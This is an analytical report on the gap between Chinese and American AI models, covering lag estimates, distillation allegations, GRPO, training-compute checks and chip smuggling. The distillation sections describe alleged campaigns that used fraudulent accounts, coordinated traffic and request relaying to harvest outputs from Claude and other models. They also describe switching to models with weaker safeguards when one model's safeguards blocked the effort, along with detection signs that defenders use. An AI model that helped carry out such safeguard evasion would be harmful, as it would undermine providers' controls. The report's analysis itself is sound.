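Epoch AI publishes the most often quoted figures. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Using this index, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trail the frontier by an average of seven months. Since 2023, the gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and American developers have built every frontier model.

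The example below shows where such a number comes from. It uses an imaginary Chinese model, released on 31 October 2025 with a score of 144, and real American scores from Epoch AI's table of the frontier.

| Model | Release date | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
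| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

1. Find the first American model that scored at least 144. This is Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. Subtract its release date from the Chinese model's. From 31 March to 31 October is 214 days.
3. Convert to months. The lag is 7.0 months.

The first step requires a choice because no American model scored exactly 144. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that an analyst can use the next model above, the next model below or a smooth line fitted to all the models. The next model above, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives a lag of 7.0 months, and the next model below, o1, gives 10.4. A straight line between the two reaches 144 in late February 2025, which gives 8.1 months. The blogger sensibly prefers smooth lines, because companies release models at irregular intervals and a lag measured from a single model depends partly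 on that model's release date.

Errors in the scores matter too. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 15 by some estimates, so one point equals about 25 days of progress and a two-point error moves the answer by about seven weeks. An error of that size is realistic, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval alone is nearly five points wide, or about four months.

With real release dates, the effect can be larger than the trend suggests. If the imaginary model's true score were 146, the three steps above would give a lag of 6.5 months; if it were 142, they would give 10.4 months. So a lag for a single model is accurate to within a couple of months at best. Epoch's average over three years is steadier but less current.

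A gap in points and a gap in months can also change independently. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months and eight points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points should take nearly seven months. Epoch compares the eight points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took about eight months to cover.

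This is probably because the frontier moved in jumps. When an American company releases a much stronger model, the gap in points widens that day, but the gap in months stays the same because the Chinese model still matches the same older American one. The gap in months grows only if Chinese developers then fail to catch up. An unusually large gap in points is therefore an early warning that the gap in months may grow.

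### Why published gaps differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks, as with DeepSeek's two months and CAISI's eight. Old tests can also mislead. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to compare models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once every good model scores above 95 percent, the test can no longer show which is ahead.

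This is also why a percentage gap between models is hard to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the top Chinese and American models were 2.7 percent apart in Stanford University's AI Index, and called this near parity. V4 was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and 34 points behind on PortBench. Without knowing how hard the test was, nobody can say whether 2.7 percent represents a lag of a few weeks or most of a year.

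Some studies compare China with the United States, and others compare open models with closed ones. Lately the two comparisons have involved many of the same models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but that overlap would shrink if an American company released a leading open model or a Chinese company kept its best one closed. Epoch's four-month gap is between open and closed models in 2026, while its seven-month gap is between the two countries since 2023. A journalist who treats these as measures of the same gap could report a dramatic narrowing that neither study found.

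Estimates of the American lead also differ because some count from a model's release and others from when it was finished. Counting from completion makes the lead longer, which is why ChinaTalk's figure includes an extra two months, but no outsider knows the true completion dates.

Lastly, the result depends on when the models are compared. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. By mid-September it ranked ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

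Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth in September in Artificial Analysis's ranking, though it had not got any worse. A ranking counts how many models are ahead, not how far ahead they are. A few American companies can therefore push a Chinese model down six places in two months by releasing several models each, even if the gap between the best Chinese and American models stays about the same. As a result, the ranking made China look nearly level in July and as if it had collapsed by September. Part of the fall may also be due to a new set of tests that Artificial Analysis adopted after 1 September.

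If China's best model was six months behind on its release day, three months later the lag will be nine months, unless a Chinese developer has released a better model. Any quoted lag should come with the name of the Chinese model and the date of the comparison.

### The estimates at the end of 2026

By November and December 2026, most estimates put the gap at six or seven months.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
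|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese and American models, by release date | 6 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk, adding time that models are held back | The same | 8 to 9 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

Most of these figures seem to rely on Epoch, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk starts from Epoch's work. The estimate in *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that focuses on global risks, also seems to come from Epoch's index. Barry's cyber figure, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, comes from Epoch too. CAISI's July figure of six months for GLM-5.2 is better support, because CAISI ran its own tests.

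Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that for a year evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind, while people in Washington kept saying that China was catching up. The evaluations support a steady gap better than a closing one. They are also consistent with some narrowing in particular skills, and UK AISI measured such narrowing in hacking.

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave a larger figure and said Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of American restrictions on chips and distillation. The article calls this an estimate but doesn't say who made it or how.

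The Tom's Hardware article takes its starting figure of a three-to-six-month gap from the software organisation Mozilla, but Mozilla's September report gave about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The article also cites Epoch's figure of six to seven months as a gap in "intelligence", although Epoch measured only hacking. The news of delays came from Reuters, whose full story appears in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The story reports that GLM-5.5 has been delayed and that Kimi K4 might slip to the middle of 2027, but it contains no estimate of the gap.

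Other nine-month figures were also circulating. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, had said that the United States was six to nine months ahead, and ChinaTalk's estimate reaches nine months if it includes models that companies hold back. Both figures describe the current gap, so neither supports a forecast that the gap will grow to nine months. Until somebody publishes a method for that forecast, it deserves no more weight than one journalist's guess.

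The guess could still be right. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so a Kimi K4 in mid-2027 would be about six months late by its usual schedule. During a delay, the lag grows by a month every month unless a rival releases a model in its place, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August and GLM-5.4 in November. A delay at one company is therefore weak evidence about the country, though delays at several would be serious.

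In Artificial Analysis' November standings, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. This suggests a wider gap than in Mozilla's report, where three points separated the best open and closed models. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests again, and nobody has worked out how many months an 18-point gap on the new scale represents.

Trend lines are an unreliable guide to the gap between open and closed models. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates had continued, open models would have caught up in less than a year. Ten weeks after Mozilla published those figures, Tom's Hardware forecast that the gap would double.

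## Telling original research from copied capability

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an American model released six months earlier. The tests couldn't show whether Z.ai would have reached that level without American models to learn from, because a model gets the same score for a skill however its makers obtained it.

Whether a developer's capabilities are original or copied matters for forecasts. A developer that reached a certain level through its own research can probably go further. One that got there by training on American models' answers will slow down if it loses access to them, and will have nobody to copy if it ever takes the lead. Most leading Chinese developers probably do some of both, so forecasters need to estimate how much of their progress would continue without copying.

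### How distillation works

A developer collects questions, such as programming tasks, and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. It saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and throws out the bad ones, for instance programs that fail their tests. Then it trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers token by token. If x is a question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student to reduce

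−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The sum is small when the student would have written nearly the same answer.

DeepSeek has published a good measurement of how much a model can gain by learning from another model's answers. For its January 2025 R1 paper, it tried two ways of improving the reasoning of a mid-sized Qwen model from Alibaba. The model solved 47 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after learning by trial and error, and 73 percent after learning from R1's answers instead. The second method needed only about 800,000 examples, a tiny amount by the standards of language models.

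A teacher model can also help train a student model by grading answers instead of supplying them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric and then used the grades in training. A student trained this way need not sound like Claude.

### Traces, and who can check them

The company whose model may have been copied has the best evidence. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some warning signs: accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. A single request for careful data analysis is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest copying. Outsiders can see these patterns only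 if the company shares its records.

Outsiders can compare a model's answers with those of the model it may have copied. After DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained V3 on answers it collected from ChatGPT, because the web is full of ChatGPT transcripts, and a developer that trains on web data will pick them up without ever querying OpenAI's models.

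Shared mistakes are more informative than shared phrases. Good models should agree on right answers, but a question can have many wrong answers, so two models that keep making the same mistakes may have a common source. But Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. So an accuser would have to show that a Chinese model shares more errors with the model it supposedly copied than with other models of similar ability.

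Uneven skills are the weakest of these signs of copying. A student model should do best on the kinds of task its makers sent to the teacher model. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 had uneven results in CAISI's programming tests, but so did OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 mini. Small size or familiarity with public tests could therefore produce the same pattern.

Dates are easy to check and can rule out some accounts of how a model was built. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports the American agencies' claim that Moonshot took "significant" data from Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3 went online on 16 July. Anthropic had switched Fable off for everyone for part of those five weeks. Moonshot had time for a last round of training on Fable's answers, but it must have built most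 of the model before Fable was available.

### What the accusers have published

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. Just Security reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. Outsiders have no evidence for this beyond OpenAI's own statements.

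Later that month Anthropic gave more detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic published these totals and a sample prompt, but not the account records others would need to check who was behind the exchanges.

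In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the accusation official in a memo. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he argues that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had made accusations earlier, and Kratsios may well have relied partly on them.

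The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint advisory on 8 September that six companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory describes methods and warning signs, and lists teacher models with the student models trained on their outputs, such as GPT-4o and Kimi K2. Press accounts of the advisory mention no traffic records that outsiders could examine.

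According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. That claim goes much further than saying the campaigns happened, and token counts can't establish it. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion copied tokens would be less than a tenth of one percent of the total. A small amount of copied material can still matter a lot in the last stages of training, as DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen showed. But we would need to know how well the models would do without the copied material before calling it the core of the strategy.

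Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days later, is the most detailed accusation so far. It names seven companies and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
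| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Not every exchange produced an answer for a student model to imitate. Z.ai used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Xiaomi used Claude to judge the quality of answers. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its model-training software, which is closer to using Claude for engineering work than to copying its capabilities.

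The two September documents overlap, but only the agencies name StepFun, while Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's account. The agencies also cover attacks on four American developers' models, so they had probably seen more than Anthropic's evidence, which makes them a partly independent source. It also makes a discrepancy over Moonshot and Fable harder to explain. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos class. The attempt on Fable that it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up and turned to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says nearly all of the customer requests Moonshot passed on went to Opus models. The agencies may know something about Moonshot and Fable that Anthropic left out, but outsiders can't tell.

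Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes passed their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. It puts the number of relayed requests at almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* says that Moonshot routed 23 million exchanges this way, but that is Anthropic's total for all of Moonshot's activity.

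Anthropic says that DeepSeek picked out some users of outside programming tools and sent their requests to Claude, so a tester who used such a tool with DeepSeek's online service may have measured Claude rather than DeepSeek's model. Outsiders can check for this with open-weight models by putting the same questions to the online service and to the downloaded weights. UK AISI and CAISI had to test Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own hosting in July, and repeating those tests on the weights would show whether the results hold.

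Several Chinese developers probably trained on the outputs of American models on a large scale. The accusations come from rival companies and three government agencies, and they are specific enough to embarrass the accusers if false, though Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to them.

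Anthropic could not precisely measure how much the Chinese models gained, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "substantial" in February. The company says its own research found that fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected can significantly improve a model, but it gives no figures.

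### The replies

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Reuters reported in June that Anthropic had accused Alibaba in a letter, and Alibaba did not respond to Global Times' request for comment before publication. Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's gains but published no training records to support its denial.

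The Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng rather than a company spokesman. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is common throughout the industry. He used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that the Chinese government also rejected the agencies' claims as unfounded, said that many companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Many companies do use distillation. Elon Musk, for example, admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. But the agencies accuse the Chinese companies of getting access by deception, and other companies'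 use of distillation does not rebut that accusation.

DeepSeek gave a more substantial reply about R1 during peer review of the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025. It said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the underlying model's training data included AI-written text already on the web. The agencies now say that DeepSeek did use outputs from American models for R1, including for reasoning. Neither side has released the data that would settle the dispute.

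In September, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Cyberspace Administration of China was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. The regulator reportedly summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had named before focusing on these two. Officials went to their offices to interview executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*.

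The inquiry is about leaked data, not distillation. Anthropic had described requests containing police records and footage from cameras near military sites, and the regulator wanted to know whether such material had reached an American company. A published finding that it had would be strong evidence for the relaying allegation, because a Chinese regulator has no wish to help Anthropic. So far the regulator has published nothing, and the investigation itself shows only that officials thought the allegation worth checking.

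### Chinese methods that others have adopted

Methods are easier to assess than training data because other laboratories can try them. DeepSeek researchers introduced one of the most widely used methods, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

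The difficulty is deciding what counts as success, because solving an easy problem should earn less credit than solving a hard one. The standard method, which OpenAI published in 2017, trains a second model, called a critic, to predict how well the first will do. The critic is often about as large as the first model, so it needs a lot of memory and computing power.

GRPO does away with the critic. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward r is compared with the rewards of the whole group:

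A = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose the model answers a question ten times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right answer gets A = 2 and each wrong one A = −0.5. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to A. On an easier question that the model gets right eight times out of ten, a right answer gets only A = 0.5.

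The idea of comparing an answer with others to the same question predates DeepSeek's work. Kool, van Hoof and Welling, in Amsterdam, published a version of it in 2019. DeepSeek combined it with the limits that OpenAI's method places on how far each step can change the model, and showed that the combination worked for a large language model. This is useful engineering research rather than a new theory of learning, but much of the progress in AI consists of such work.

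The best evidence that GRPO works comes from the French company Mistral. *Magistral* (2025) describes how Mistral trained its own model with a modified GRPO, without examples from any other reasoning model. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from about 27 percent to 74 percent. One of the modifications came from DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that ByteDance and Tsinghua University had published in March 2025. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built on both methods to train its OLMo 3 models, released that November.

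Many other researchers tried DeepSeek's approach on Alibaba's Qwen models, but their reproductions are less convincing. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) showed that one Qwen model improved by 21 points on a mathematics test when the rewards were random, compared with 29 points when they were correct. Most of the apparent benefit in such an experiment may therefore come from something already in the Qwen model, a problem Mistral's result doesn't have.

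Mistral's success shows that a capable laboratory can get strong reasoning without a teacher model. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek did the same, since a laboratory can invent a method and still use someone else's data with it. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, needs questions and a way to grade the answers, and Anthropic says Chinese companies obtained both from Claude, among other things.

Architecture is better evidence of original work, because an online service returns text and doesn't reveal how the model is built. A language model keeps a record of every earlier token in memory as it generates text, and this record becomes very large in long conversations. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, compresses the record. DeepSeek reported that V2 needed 93 percent less memory for it than the company's previous large model. Mistral used the same design in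 Mistral Large 3, which anyone can confirm from the released weights. An American company may have had a similar design earlier and kept it secret, so outsiders can establish only that DeepSeek published first.

Foreign companies also build on whole Chinese models. In March 2026 the American software company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's choice shows that Kimi was good, but it is weak evidence that Moonshot's research was original. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, Composer 2 would have inherited some of Claude's skills through Kimi.

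The evidence that Chinese research is original is strong for architecture and training methods, but much weaker for the data that gave the latest models their skill at programming and using tools. Accusations of copying are most specific about that data, and the companies publish least about it.

### What should happen if the copying stops

If American developers managed to cut off Chinese access to their models' outputs, the capability lag would show how much the copying had contributed. Suppose the American frontier rises by g points a year and Chinese developers can manage c points a year alone. Each month, the lag then grows by

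1 − c/g months

The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If Chinese developers could gain 14 points a year on their own, their lag would stay the same. If they gained 10, the lag would grow by about three and a half months each year, and if they gained 7, it would grow by six months.

An effect of that size takes time to see. If Chinese models improved by 10 points a year, their lag would take about seven months to grow by two months, and a change that small is within the margin of error for a single model. The effect would probably also start late, because companies can keep training on answers they have already collected.

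In practice, the cut will be partial. Anthropic strengthened its defences with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that hidden reasoning is now causing DeepSeek difficulty. But when Fable's safeguards hindered Z.ai's researchers, they switched to other American models. Chinese companies can also buy transcripts from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

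The data from late 2026 are still weak evidence of how much copying mattered. At the end of the year the lag was close to its average since 2023, which would be expected if copying mattered little, but also if it mattered a lot and the effect had not had time to appear. A longer lag in 2027 would also be ambiguous, because the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas chips in the same autumn. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay of Z.ai's next model to the chip shortage.

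Comparing companies could help to separate the effect of losing access to American models from that of a chip shortage. ByteDance is on neither the agencies' list nor Anthropic's. If the accused companies fell behind it after the crackdown, that would suggest they had depended on American outputs, unless ByteDance had kept more chips. Comparing skills could also help. Losing access to Claude should hurt programming and tool use most, since those were the main targets, while a chip shortage should slow progress more generally.

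A Chinese model that clearly led the world in some broad ability would be stronger evidence of original research than any change in the lag, because its developers would have had no better model to copy. No Chinese model has yet done that on Epoch's overall index.

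## Estimating computing power, money and staff

Outsiders can estimate a laboratory's resources without getting inside. A handful of companies design nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, and most of them publish sales figures. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are visible in satellite images. Publicly traded companies must publish accounts. Outsiders can't learn from this evidence what the researchers have discovered, but they can narrow down what the researchers could have done, because training a model requires enough chips.

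### Checking DeepSeek's claim

In December 2024 DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also gives the numbers an outsider needs to check the claim. V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

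1. Work out the training compute. Each active parameter takes part in about six operations per token: two when the model makes a prediction and four when training works out how to correct it. So the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Divide by the time. The reported hours come to about 10 billion seconds, so each chip did about 330 trillion operations a second.
3. Compare this with the chip's maximum speed. *It's All Training* (2026) gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the H800 roughly matches it. DeepSeek's chips therefore ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak.

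A third of the peak is believable, because chips in training spend time waiting for data and for each other and so never reach their peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same rule of six and reports 18 to 21 percent of the peak of a newer Nvidia chip. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process twice as fast, so it needed only about a sixth of the 8-bit peak.

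The best support for DeepSeek's figure comes from people who trained the same design. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), about Nvidia's training software, reports 368 trillion operations a second per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s. That is 12 percent faster than DeepSeek's figure, but the conditions were easier because the H100 has faster connections than DeepSeek's chips and the engineers forced the work to spread evenly across the model.

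The check can't rule out that DeepSeek used one and a half times the hours it reported. Its chips would then have run at 22 percent of their 16-bit peak, which is believable because Beam's developers achieved about the same. ChinaTalk's analyst Nick Corvino suspects under-reporting of this size, since Chinese companies have reasons to look efficient and to play down how many chips they use. The check would have exposed a much bolder claim, such as 500,000 hours, because the chips would have had to run at more than nine-tenths of even their 8-bit peak.

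### What 5.6 million dollars leaves out

DeepSeek multiplied the GPU hours used to train its V3 model by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour and got $5.576 million. Many people took this for the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek had said in the same report that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

The headline figure also leaves out the cost of buying chips. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, values H100s in two of its cases at about $25,000 each. At that price the cluster would have cost about $51 million, nine times the headline figure, although DeepSeek could keep using it afterwards.

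The final stage of V3's training took only 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000. But in that stage V3 was trained to reason using one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the $10,000 presumably doesn't include the cost of developing that model.

American developers have the same accounting problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, cites DeepSeek's figure as an example of developers reducing a model's cost to a single number. The institute's model would have cost $2.75 million at the same hourly rate. But the institute repeated the later stages many times to find good settings, and a count of pretraining hours excludes that work.

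### The same check on a 2026 model

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives active parameters and training tokens for two newer models. The table uses DeepSeek's own figure for V3's hours. For the V4 models, it shows the hours DeepSeek would have needed on H800s running at the same speed as in V3's training.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | H800 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
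| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 million |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 million |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.2 million |

If the chips ran at only a fifth of their peak, V4-Pro would have needed 13.6 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, its main training run would have cost between $16 million and $27 million.

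DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro without a secret stock of chips. StepFun, a smaller Chinese developer, trained a model on 4,096 H800s, according to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). A cluster of that size would take 84 to 139 days to train V4-Pro. V4-Pro's training compute is about a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in China's draft export rules, which fits ChinaTalk's view that no released Chinese model had reached it.

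This check is becoming less useful because it covers only pretraining, when a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Qian cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining will fall from 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute to 7 percent, while post-training, the later work on skills such as reasoning, will rise from about 5 percent to 55 percent. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field and then taught one model to imitate them all. Nobody can calculate how much compute this took from the number of parameters and pretraining tokens.

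### Counting the country's chips

Chinese developers can get computing power by buying legally imported, smuggled or Chinese-made chips, or by renting chips in other countries. To make a national estimate, analysts convert all of these into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's.

In the spring of 2026 Aqib Zakaria added up the four sources in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

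| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total comes from adding the four low figures and the four high figures separately. That would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, a 90 percent range would be about 2.2 to 4 million. The true uncertainty may still be wider, since Zakaria had to guess some of the four ranges.

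Counting in H100-equivalents also obscures differences between chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but a lot of memory bandwidth. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. A country with many H20s can therefore serve more users than its total suggests, though it can't train larger models than the total suggests.

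A day later, Corvino published an estimate based on demand rather than supply, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. He added up the work that Chinese chips must be doing, from chatbots to surveillance, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts hadn't consulted each other, so the agreement looks impressive.

The demand estimate is weaker confirmation than it looks. Corvino estimated that running finished models keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy at any moment. He divided that by 55 percent to allow for idle chips, added 128,000 for training, and divided the sum by 20 percent, his guess at the share of all China's chips that are working at a given time. Both divisions allow for idle chips. His training total averages about 34,000 chips working around the clock, so about 271,000 are busy altogether. Dividing that by 20 percent gives only 1.4 million,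 and using his full range for the share, 10 to 30 percent, gives 0.9 to 2.7 million.

A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials were counting 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. This is closer to a real cross-check, but it depends on the 16-bit assumption, and local governments have reasons to report large numbers.

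### Smuggled chips

In the largest recent study of smuggling, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the computing power in the country.

The study estimates the number from both the supply and demand sides of the trade. The first method starts with indictments and press reports that allege chips left legitimate supply chains. The alleged diversions total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres contained.

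Epoch then has to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists find a quarter of all smuggling, partly because that is about the detection rate for tax evasion. The plausible range is 10 to 80 percent, and the estimate of total smuggling is eight times higher at a 10 percent detection rate than at 80 percent.

The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters have found 70 to 100 dealers, but annual sales per dealer could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips. Its central estimate is 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the first method.

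Zakaria's 452,000 is well inside Epoch's range. The two estimates differ partly because Epoch thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell models. Zakaria's figure is also sensitive to new evidence. The Supermicro indictment alone led him to raise his estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on anyone getting caught. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ for reasons other than smuggling, and some of these servers may belong to cases that Epoch has already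 counted. Even so, a gap that large on a single route makes the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe.

### Chinese chips

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of Zakaria's figure for domestic production. Outsiders can estimate the number of chips fairly easily from company reports, but they know less about how well the chips work because they have few independent tests of them at scale. A chip that runs slower than advertised adds less computing power than the table suggests.

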